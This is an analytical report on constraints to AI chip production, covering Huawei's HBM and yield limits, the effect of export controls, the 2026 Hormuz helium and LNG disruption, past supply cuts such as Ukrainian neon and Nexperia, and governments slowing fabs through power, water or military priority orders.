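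Huawei can get processor dies more easily than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of HBM.

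Prices are further evidence of this. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for its 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

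*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship, the 960DT. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The American rule bans HBM sold by itself, but whether a packaged chip needs a licence depends on its processor, so smugglers attach the memory to processors too weak to need one. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so it is better evidence of scarcity than of how much HBM is smuggled in.

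Chinese HBM may be even scarcer than Epoch AI assumes. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming the manufacturer.

Yield is a further constraint, and it has already changed Huawei's designs. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

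yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor. If 70% of these work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. Huawei cut its AI dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. On the example's figures, that would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Because more of the smaller dies fit on each wafer, SMIC would get over three times as many good ones. The cost is a weaker chip, and McGuire took the 950's lower performance as a sign that Chinese fabs were struggling.

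To find out which shortage matters most, Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 this comes to 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, and Epoch AI expects it to fall to 11 × 9, or about 100, by 2028. HBM explains most of the gap now, but it should matter less as CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Nvidia's chips will keep improving on processes that SMIC cannot copy without better lithography. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, Epoch AI estimates that it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

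The memory ban has therefore limited how many AI chips China can make, but China will probably overcome this limit within a few years. The lithography controls take longer to have an effect and are harder to overcome.

### Did the controls cost China years?

McGuire argues that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls are working. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, with the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's late-2024 B200 arriving in late 2028. The lag in fabrication is longer. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020, and Epoch AI doubts that SMIC will get beyond an equivalent process before 2030.

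The export controls probably delayed chip fabrication in China by several years, because with ASML's EUV machines China could have avoided most of the work of developing its own. SMIC was already well behind TSMC before 2022, so the controls explain only part of its lag. Nobody can observe how far SMIC would have got with EUV machines, and no estimate separates the effect of the controls from the earlier gap.

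Critics reply that China found ways around the rules and built up its own industry faster because of them. Besides the stockpiled and smuggled memory, Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary. The state has paid for much of the response. A third national chip fund, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, according to *Intelligence Portal* (2026). According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, one senior official, Ding Xuexiang, leads both the body that coordinates Chinese science and the one that steers chip policy, so that money can go quickly to "bottleneck technologies".

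Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chip development sped up as the controls tightened, and that scarcity also pushed Chinese laboratories towards more efficient models. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a Bernstein projection that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market will fall to 8% in 2026, while Huawei takes about half. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected its AI chip sales to grow by at least 60% this year.

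But a larger market share doesn't mean that China has more compute than it would have had without the controls. Buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's, and higher prices raise revenue without adding chips. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August 2026 and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. The timing is also weak evidence, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. Jinhua is evidence that Chinese governments were already spending billions on domestic memory in 2016, before any of these controls.

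The argument that export controls have sped up China's chip industry is more convincing for controls on finished chips than for controls on equipment. Withholding Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, who bring it income and bug reports, while withholding lithography machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Selling China more Nvidia chips would take customers from Huawei, but slowing a country's fabs delays its AI only if it cannot buy or rent chips elsewhere. McGuire calculated that three million H200s, which the Trump administration had just decided to allow, would give China more compute in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

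The controls have also done little to slow AI hardware worldwide. TSMC's advanced lines are full, so Nvidia can sell other customers the chips that China doesn't get.

The long-run effect depends on whether China can make the blocked machines or do without them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects China to have its own advanced lithography only after 2030.

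Huawei is trying to work around its lithography limits by stacking layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports a 54% gain in transistor density in a 2026 phone chip and aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Large AI chips will be much harder to stack. If only 12% of dies work, only about 1% of stacks made from two untested dies will work. Huawei plans no stacked Ascend AI chip before 2030.

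Huawei is using similar bonding methods to address the memory shortage. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) describes a custom design that joins five layers of memory and has twice as many data connections as HBM4, the latest standard. Huawei's researchers will present the design in February 2027, but a design does not show that anyone can mass-produce the memory.

Besides relying on engineering, the Chinese government has answered earlier controls by restricting exports of minerals that foreign fabs need. It also denounced the measures in the US defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

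## Can a war or an embargo cut fabs off from energy and materials?

Fabs everywhere depend on imported gases, metals and fuel, so China's mineral controls are only one way to cut off their supplies. A war far from any fab can also do so by accident. The largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf, and struck the Qatari plant that makes about a third of the world's helium. Chip production kept growing, although by mid-March some commentators thought Taiwan's chip industry was days or weeks from a crisis.

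### What fabs get from the Gulf

Fabs use helium mainly for cooling, but also to find leaks. A wafer must stay at a constant temperature while a machine etches it, so the machine blows helium over the wafer's back to carry heat away. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, quotes Jong-hwan Lee, a South Korean professor of semiconductor devices, who sees no viable replacement for helium in current manufacturing processes.

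Helium comes out of the ground mixed with natural gas. Qatar separates the two at Ras Laffan, the world's largest plant for liquefied natural gas (LNG), so when gas production stops there, helium production stops too. Taiwan had become very dependent on this site. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, calculates from customs data that 86% of Taiwan's helium imports came from Qatar in 2025. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) gives Qatar's share of all rare gas imports as nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar.

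Fabs also depend on Gulf gas for electricity. Taiwan generated nearly 48% of its power from LNG in 2025 and bought 34% of that LNG from Qatar, so Qatari gas supplied about 16% of the island's electricity. South Korea generates nearly a third of its power from gas. TechInsights' *Why the Strait of Hormuz is a Semiconductor Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2026) argues that fabs need uninterrupted power more than cheap power, because even a brief disturbance can ruin wafers. The 2010 stoppage at Toshiba's flash-memory plant is an example.

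How long a reserve lasts depends on how much of the supply is missing:

days until the stock runs out = S / (L − R)

where S is the stock, measured in days of normal use, L is the share of supply lost, and R is the share that buyers replace or save. If R reaches L, the stock never runs out.

Taiwan had 11 days of LNG in reserve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*. With a third of its imports gone and nothing to replace them, the reserve would have lasted about a month. South Korean chipmakers probably held several months of helium. If they had three months' worth, losing 65% of imports would have used it up in about four and a half months, or by mid-July. TSMC said it had a safety stock of helium but did not give its size.

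Helium travels as a very cold liquid, and it can stay in its shipping container for only 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes through the valves. About 200 of these containers, which cost around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East when the strait closed, so even suppliers with spare helium elsewhere had to find containers to ship it in.

### From February to the autumn

Qatar stopped producing LNG and helium on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from supplying its customers. More strikes on 18 and 19 March caused damage that Qatar's state energy company expects will take three to five years to repair. The damage cut only 17% of the country's LNG export capacity and 14% of its helium exports, so most of the loss came from the shutdown and the closed strait.

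A ceasefire in April did little to restore shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which about 125 to 140 ships a day had used before the war. By 9 June, only nine loaded LNG tankers had left through the strait since the war began, according to MarineLink's *Fifth Qatari-Controlled LNG Tanker Exits Hormuz Strait* (2026). Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June but declared the strait shut again within days, citing Israeli strikes in Lebanon, as MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026) reports.

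Fighting resumed in July, and in August ship trackers saw no Qatari LNG cross the Strait of Hormuz, though some tankers may have sailed with their transponders off. Traffic rose in September to its highest level in more than two months, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Boosts LNG Traffic Via Hormuz as Global Shortage Bites* (2026). In mid-October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported that a helium shortage was still affecting a range of industries.

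China added to the shortage on 10 July by temporarily banning helium exports. It produces at most 15% of the helium it uses and buys much of the rest from Qatar. An economist quoted in ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026) thought the ban was meant to protect China's own chipmakers and might have little effect abroad because China exports little helium. Taiwan had bought about 5% of its helium from China.

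### Were the March forecasts wrong?

Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan said it had secured LNG until mid-May, and that chipmakers could get helium from other countries. The article's headline was more alarming, describing the blockade as "days away from crippling Taiwan's semiconductor industry". A crisis within days would have required nearly all of Taiwan's LNG imports to stop. A war in the Gulf threatened about a third of them, though a blockade of Taiwan itself could stop the rest.

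Other forecasts were more careful. Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026) warned about a protracted war. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant quoted by Chan, expected the helium shortage to be felt in a few weeks, but he expected suppliers to prioritize chipmakers and hospitals. He was right to expect a helium shortage and to doubt that it would cause a chip shortage.

TSMC's results are the best evidence on chips.

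| Quarter of 2026 | Supply from the Gulf | TSMC's revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Qatar stops production on 2 March | $35.9 billion | 66.2% |
| April to June | Very few LNG tankers leave the Gulf | $40.2 billion | 67.7% |
| July to September | No visible Qatari LNG shipments in August, some in September | $46.7 billion | 66.4% |
| October to December | Helium still short in October | $52.3 to $54.3 billion (company forecast) | – |

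On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, executives expected no near-term effect on operations but warned that some gases and chemicals would probably become more expensive, which might reduce profits. But gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, rose in the second quarter. It fell in the third, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to growing shipments of 2-nanometre chips. By July, the executives' prepared remarks no longer mentioned helium or energy.

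Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it can rise with prices. But on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC gave fuller use of its fabs as one reason for its better margin, which would be unlikely if any essential input were short. Third-quarter revenue is a stronger test because wafers take months to finish, so a stoppage in April or May would have cut summer deliveries. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that revenue for that quarter exceeded the top of TSMC's forecast, $45.8 billion. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company expects sales to jump again in the fourth quarter.

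TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, grew by 20% in the second quarter, while revenue from smartphone chips fell by 4%. Helium probably had nothing to do with the fall, since TSMC attributed weak consumer demand to expensive components and economic uncertainty.

Samsung and SK Hynix both declined in March to discuss their helium stocks, though South Korea's chip industry association called short-term supplies sufficient. Neither company seems to have run short later. Bernstein estimates their combined HBM revenue at over $16 billion in the third quarter, by which time a three-month stock would have run out. High memory prices account for some of that revenue, so it is only a rough measure of how many chips they made.

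### Why the fabs kept running

Chipmakers could afford to outbid almost everyone else for the remaining helium. EPRINC's *Strait of Hormuz Closure* (2026), a note from an American energy research group, puts world demand in 2025 at 182 million cubic metres and Qatar's output at 63 million. Losing all of Qatar's output would leave about 119 million. EPRINC attributes 17% of demand to makers of chips, displays and optical fibre, while a Moody's analyst, Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, attributes about a quarter to chip companies. On either figure, the remaining supply would be between two and a half and four times what chipmakers need.

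Helium is also cheap relative to chips. At EPRINC's normal contract prices of about $12 to $26 a cubic metre, the chip industry spends between $0.4 billion and $1.2 billion a year on it. If the price doubled, the world's chipmakers together would pay at most another $1.2 billion a year, which is less than 3% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter.

Helium stocks lasted long enough for deliveries to be rearranged. In *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Petroni and Orru cite Quinn-Barabanov's estimate that underground caverns hold more helium than the industry consumes in a year. The gas supplier Linde opened a cavern in Texas in 2025 with room for over 3 billion cubic feet, or about 85 million cubic metres. If full, it could replace Qatar's output for 16 months. Air Products drew on its own cavern in Texas to keep customers supplied, and Air Liquide, one of TSMC's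 main suppliers, planned to use underground storage in Europe.

By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Russia could have supplied more, but sanctions kept its Amur plant running below capacity, though Taiwan has no general ban on Russian gas products.

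Recycling reduces the amount of helium a fab has to buy. After a helium shortage in 2021, TSMC expanded its recovery equipment, and Simorre reports recovery rates of up to 80% to 90%. A fab that recovers 80% of its helium needs a fifth as much fresh gas, so the same stock lasts five times as long. Few fabs will recover that much overall, because some uses allow almost no recovery. Fortune (2026) gives leak detection as an example.

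LNG was harder to replace because Taiwan had little in storage. The state importer, CPC, bought American and Australian cargoes, some of them originally bound for Japan and South Korea. Those countries reportedly cooperated, partly because they wanted Taiwan to keep making chips. Taiwan's government also asked for more coal-fired power, and the state utility, Taipower, applied to restart a nuclear plant that had closed in 2025.

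Taiwan's taxpayers paid for much of this. CPC expected extra costs of about $6.5 billion by June or July. Taipower's gas price rose by nearly 42% in April, adding about $315 million a month to its costs, but the government decided not to raise electricity prices. TSMC could have borne the increase, since Taipower's extra costs for the whole island came to a little over 2% of TSMC's average monthly revenue in the second quarter. If cargoes had not been available, money would not have helped, and the government would have had to decide whose power to cut.

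Smaller chipmakers had a harder time, because those making older, cheaper chips often have no equipment to recycle helium. A Taiwanese economist told Simorre in April that helium costs were already reducing some of their margins. Naphtha, an oil product from which suppliers make other chip materials, also became scarcer. In *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials*, Chiang (2026) found costs rising in July but no direct shortage of chips.

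If helium had become scarce enough to limit production, chipmakers would probably have cut AI chips last. A Bloomberg analyst expected them to reserve helium for high-margin AI chips and make fewer of the less profitable ones, and people in Taiwan's industry told Simorre much the same. They thought chips for cars and consumer electronics might run short if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter.

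### Ukrainian neon in 2022

Chipmakers had already coped with losing much of their supply of another gas, neon. It makes up most of the gas in the lasers of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the coarser layers of even advanced chips. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, Reuters reported that two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, had stopped production. Reuters calculated that the two had made 45% to 54% of the world's semiconductor-grade neon.

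Prices rose many times over, but no leading chipmaker had to stop its fabs for lack of neon. Neon prices had also soared in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Since then, chipmakers had found other suppliers and built up stocks, and laser makers had found ways to use less gas. Chinese companies increased production in 2022, and by October SK Hynix was buying about 40% of its neon from Korean suppliers.

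Fabs can switch suppliers of neon and helium more easily than suppliers of many other chip materials. Both gases are elements, so a fab only has to check the purity of the new supply. A specialised chemical from a new supplier may need months of testing before engineers trust it on a production line.

### Japan's chemicals for South Korea

An embargo can target a specific country and a specific material that fabs need. In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each export of three materials to South Korea: photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that fabs use to print patterns; hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, used mainly in displays. South Korea was buying over 90% of its photoresist and polyimide from Japan, and about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride. Japan cited security concerns, but South Korea saw the move as retaliation for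 court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August 2019, but Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running. They used their stocks and looked for other sources, and Samsung reportedly obtained photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. Japan approved the first photoresist shipment in early August and some hydrogen fluoride by the end of the month. It lifted the export controls in March 2023.

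Japan's 2019 export controls did more lasting damage to Japan's sales than to South Korea's fabs. Korean companies began making very pure hydrogen fluoride themselves, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. But Japan never withheld photoresist for long, so the episode does not show that South Korea could have managed without it. Replacing over 90% of the supply of a material as specialised as photoresist would have been far harder than replacing the hydrogen fluoride.

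### China's mineral controls

China's controls on gallium and germanium were unlikely to stop AI chip production, because the processors and memory in AI chips are made from silicon. Fabs use some germanium in advanced transistors, but they need very little and can get it from recycling or from producers outside China. Gallium matters more for radar, lasers and power electronics. TSMC is closing a fab that specialises in gallium nitride and plans to use the space to support leading-edge production.

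China's December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also evaded. In July 2025 Reuters reported that, according to customs data, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had surged after the ban, and much of the metal appeared to be Chinese. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete Chinese embargo on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of its output.

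Rare earths gave China a stronger position. These metals go into the magnets that drive motors in chipmaking machines, the compounds that polish wafers and the coatings that protect etching chambers. China dominates their refining. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks a magnet shortage closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week. Fabs were less exposed because their machines already contained the magnets. A fab that can't get new magnets can keep working until parts wear out, but it will have trouble expanding.

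On 9 October 2025 China announced rules under which foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, memory with 256 layers or more, and the machines that make or test them. The American rules of October 2022 had similar thresholds. China could in principle have used its rules to delay supplies for nearly every AI chip fab in the world.

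China suspended the October rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The rules' main provisions had not yet taken effect, so nobody found out how strictly China would apply them. China also suspended its general ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026.

China then extended each suspension by two months. The rare-earth rules are now on hold until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The ban on the other minerals is on hold until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on sales to the American military remains in force. The short extensions keep pressure on the trade talks and would let China respond quickly if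 Congress passes the new chip restrictions in the annual defence bill.

### Nexperia and the missing car parts

A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, stopped car factories rather than fabs. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips such as diodes and transistors, which switch and regulate current in almost every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a Cold War law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production to China.

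China retaliated on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages about 70% of its products in China, so European fabs could keep making wafers while carmakers waited for usable chips. Later that month, Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, which halted part of the supply chain. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada.

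China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the two halves of the company remained in conflict, and Honda had to stop plants in Japan and China around the new year.

Carmakers could easily have paid ten times the usual price for a part that costs a few cents, but they kept small stocks, and approving another supplier's part for use in a car takes time. AI hardware could face the same problem after the processor leaves the fab, because packaging is even more concentrated and an AI server also needs many cheap components.

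### When does a cut stop production?

| Case | Input | Share lost | Duration | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 2026 | Helium | Up to a third of world supply; 86% of Taiwan's imports at risk | From March; shortage continuing in October | No visible loss at TSMC; higher costs for smaller chipmakers |
| Hormuz, 2026 | LNG | Up to 34% of Taiwan's imports | From March, with some recovery in September | No reported loss; the state absorbed most of the cost |
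| Ukraine, 2022 | Neon | About half of semiconductor-grade supply | Several months before others filled the gap | No major stoppage; much higher prices |
| Japan and South Korea, 2019 | Three chemicals | All Japanese hydrogen fluoride for about a month; delays for the others | Controls lasted until March 2023 | No stoppage; South Korea developed its own suppliers |
| China and the United States, 2024–25 | Gallium, germanium and antimony | Direct Chinese exports, though some arrived through other countries | Eleven months before the suspension | No known effect on AI chips |
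| China's October 2025 rules | Rare earths | None; China suspended the main provisions first | Suspended until January 2027 | None |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Packaging of simple chips | Most of one company's finished output | About a month of full restrictions, then months of disruption | Car plants stopped |

A cut in supply raises fabs' costs rather than stopping production when other suppliers have enough for the fabs and can deliver it before stocks run out. Helium met both conditions in 2026, even though Taiwan had been buying nearly all its helium from one country. The share of imports from a hostile or endangered supplier is therefore a poor guide to the danger. How much the rest of the world can supply and how many other buyers the fabs can outbid matter more.

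Losing a supplier stops production when almost nobody else makes the input, or when replacements cannot reach the fab. Photoresist is a plausible example of an input with few alternative suppliers, because Japanese companies dominate the market and fabs tune their processes to particular products. A blockade of Taiwan would keep replacements out, since LNG tankers redirected from other suppliers could not reach the island. Electricity leaves the least room for error, because a fab cannot store weeks of it.

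Governments that want to slow AI would therefore gain little by restricting a commodity that fabs use in small amounts, because hospitals, laboratories and makers of cheaper chips would run short long before TSMC stopped making AI processors.

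## When would a government slow the fabs on its own soil?

A government can slow its own fabs by cutting their electricity or water, ordering them to serve military customers first, or banning exports of what they make. In recent decades, fabs have lost more output to power shortages than to military orders.

### Electricity in Texas, water in Taiwan

In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas with too little electricity, and the state's grid operator told utilities to reduce demand. Austin's city-owned utility asked industrial customers to shut down on 16 February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's S2 Fab Shutdown in Texas*. Samsung shut down its fab there, and NXP, a large supplier of automotive chips, idled two, as King (2021) reported in *Texas power failures shut down chip factories*.

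The emergency lasted only days, but Samsung's fab took over a month to return to full capacity. DCD's *Samsung foundry Texas shutdown cost $360m* puts the loss at 300 to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million) on 71,000 wafers, or roughly $3,800 to $5,100 per wafer. This was a fairly good outcome for such a stoppage. A Samsung executive quoted in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* said the company knew about the outage in advance, had time to prepare and recovered earlier than expected. The research firm TrendForce estimated that the closure affected only 1% to 2% of the world's foundry capacity for 12-inch wafers. Data centres in Texas kept running, so the emergency reduced the supply of new chips but not the use of existing ones.

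Taiwan made the opposite choice a few weeks later, during its worst drought in more than half a century. The authorities had already asked manufacturers in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, to use 13% less mains water, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Water Shortage Threatens Taiwan’s Tech Industry Development* (2021). From 6 April the government cut supplies to two science parks in Taichung by 15%. Households and other non-industrial users in the area had no water for two days a week, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. The government also stopped irrigating about 74,000 hectares of farmland.

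TSMC trucked in water and reported no effect on production from February to May (Barrett, 2021, *Taiwan’s drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*). Micron expected higher costs (Bangkok Post, *Taiwan drought threatens to make chip shortage worse*).

A longer drought would have been harder to manage. DW reported that the government planned to raise the cut to 17% in both chip hubs if no rain came by 1 June. According to Verdict, TSMC used 156,000 tons of water a day across all its operations in 2019. A 17% cut across all of them would have been about 26,500 tons a day, or more than 1,300 loads for a 20-ton tanker. Heavy rain ended the drought in June.

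Texas and Taiwan faced different choices. The Texas storm killed more than 200 people, many of them from cold, and a fab's electricity, unlike its water, can't be delivered by truck. Taiwan could protect its most valuable industry by giving up a rice harvest and accepting a great deal of inconvenience. China made the same choice as Texas in August 2022, when Sichuan province ordered factories to stop for six days, then extended the order, to save electricity for homes during a heatwave. Texas Instruments has a fab there.

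### How a priority order works

The United States has the best-documented system for putting military orders first. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) manages most industrial orders under it. An order has priority only if it carries a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying that it is for national defence. According to BIS's *Processing DPAS Rated Orders Flowchart* (2025), a company that prioritises an order missing any of these has no legal protection against claims from the customers it delays.

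A rated order is marked either DO or DX. Under the federal procurement rules in *Subpart 11.6*, DO orders take precedence over unrated ones, and DX orders over both. The Pentagon reserves DX for its most urgent programmes.

Suppose a fully booked American fab is making AI chips for a cloud company when a DO order arrives for radar chips. The fab must normally accept the order and, if it cannot make both on time, postpone the unrated AI chips. If a DX order for missile chips follows, the missile chips go ahead of the radar chips. The fab also places rated orders with its own suppliers, so the priority extends to wafers and chemicals. If the fab cannot meet the delivery date even by giving the order priority, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet, according to FEMA's *Information for Contractors About Priority Rated Orders*.

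The rules do not specify which unrated customer has to wait, so a fab could postpone phone chips and keep making AI chips if its lines can make both and AI customers pay more.

A rated order can still nearly stop sales of a product that depends on one busy factory. In December 2020 the US government's orders for Covid-19 vaccines took over capacity at Catalent, a contract drug manufacturer that also made Horizon Therapeutics' eye-disease drug Tepezza. Sales of Tepezza fell from more than $300 million in that quarter to about $2 million in the next.

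Nvidia depends on TSMC much as Horizon depended on Catalent, but American ratings have no legal force in Taiwan. They apply to Nvidia and to TSMC's fabs in Arizona. The US government could make Nvidia deliver finished chips to the Pentagon before Microsoft or Google, which would change who gets AI chips without reducing the number made.

Banning exports to one country also tends to change who buys the chips, since other customers would buy whatever was left unsold, as with the American controls on China. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip sales to South Africa over a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days. A US Senate proposal that autumn, the GAIN AI Act, would have made American companies offer advanced AI chips to domestic buyers before selling them to China, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill. A ban on all exports would be different for Taiwan,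 since North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue.

### What happened to cars and radios in 1942

The US government went much further in the Second World War. President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, and within weeks it had stopped civilian car production. American factories made nearly 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941 and 139 in 1943. In March 1942 the board ordered manufacturers to stop making household radios by late April, though they had made roughly 13 million the year before. Civilian production resumed only in 1945.

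The board wanted the factories, metals and workers for the war. Carmakers switched to tanks, trucks and aircraft. Radio makers switched to military radios and radar, and their total output grew many times over. The orders made new radios hard for civilians to get, but they sped up the development of electronics.

An American president could try something similar today, because the Defense Production Act also allows the government to allocate materials and facilities. To control the civilian market for a material, the president must find both that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips would probably meet the first condition already.

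Whether such an order slowed AI would depend on whether the government treated AI chips as civilian goods, like household radios, or as military equipment, like radar. Stopping sales of AI chips to consumer businesses while expanding production for the military would slow some companies' AI but could speed up hardware progress.

### Has war stopped the fabs in Israel?

Intel's fab in Kiryat Gat, about 20 miles from Gaza, makes 10-nanometre processors for laptops and servers. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the army called up over 1,500 of Intel's Israeli employees, or about 15%, according to an interview with the heads of Intel Israel published by Technion Canada. Axios' *Israel grants Intel $3.2 billion for $25 billion chip plant* (2023) reports that Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, put the share at about 17% including contractors. Gelsinger also said that the Israeli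 teams had not missed producing a single wafer. He said this on television while praising his staff, so it is weaker evidence than production figures would be.

The 2026 war with Iran was a harder test because Iranian missiles could reach the whole country. In early March the Israeli authorities allowed workplaces to open only if employees had access to a protected area. Essential plants could keep operating and require staff to come in, and the government counted high-tech among the critical industries (Lustman, *Updated emergency guidelines affecting workplaces*, 2026). Similar rules had applied during the war with Iran in June 2025. A general permit also allowed working weeks of up to 67 hours, which helped employers cover for absent staff. Nearly half of the companies in the Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Survey Amidst the War* (2026) reported widespread absences, though most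 kept operating.

Reports conflict on whether the war disrupted Tower Semiconductor, Israel's largest foundry. TrendForce's *Israel Unrest Disrupts Tower; Orders Reportedly Shift to Vanguard, PSMC* (2026), published three days after the war began, relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report that Tower's shipments were disrupted and that customers were moving orders to Taiwan. Six days later, Tower said its Israeli fab was running as usual and that the authorities had classed it as essential, according to SemiMedia's *Tower Semiconductor says Israel fabs running normally amid security situation* (2026).

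Tower's sales fit its own account better. Tower Semiconductor (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $414 million, 15% more than a year earlier, and forecast $455 million for the second quarter. In August, Tower Semiconductor (2026) announced that second-quarter revenue was a record $460 million. Tower also has fabs abroad, so these figures could hide a modest loss in Israel. Both reports could be partly right, because nervous customers may look for another supplier while the fab is still working.

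Intel's company-wide results are weaker evidence about Kiryat Gat. Intel sold fewer chips in the first quarter than a year earlier and blamed supply constraints (Intel, 2026), but the war covered only the last four weeks of that quarter. In the second quarter, Intel's revenue rose 25% to $16.1 billion, and the company credited better factory yields and faster production (Intel, 2026).

The clearest evidence comes from an industrial accident. In October 2026 an explosion during a delivery killed two workers at Intel's Kiryat Gat fab and closed it for two weeks. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) calls this the worst documented damage at any Intel factory, and notes that Intel had feared a missile strike during the war. Intel's finance chief expected the closure to cost about $600 million in revenue over two quarters, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Intel оценила потери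 от взрыва на заводе в Кирьят-Гате* (2026). That is about 2% of Intel's sales at its current rate.

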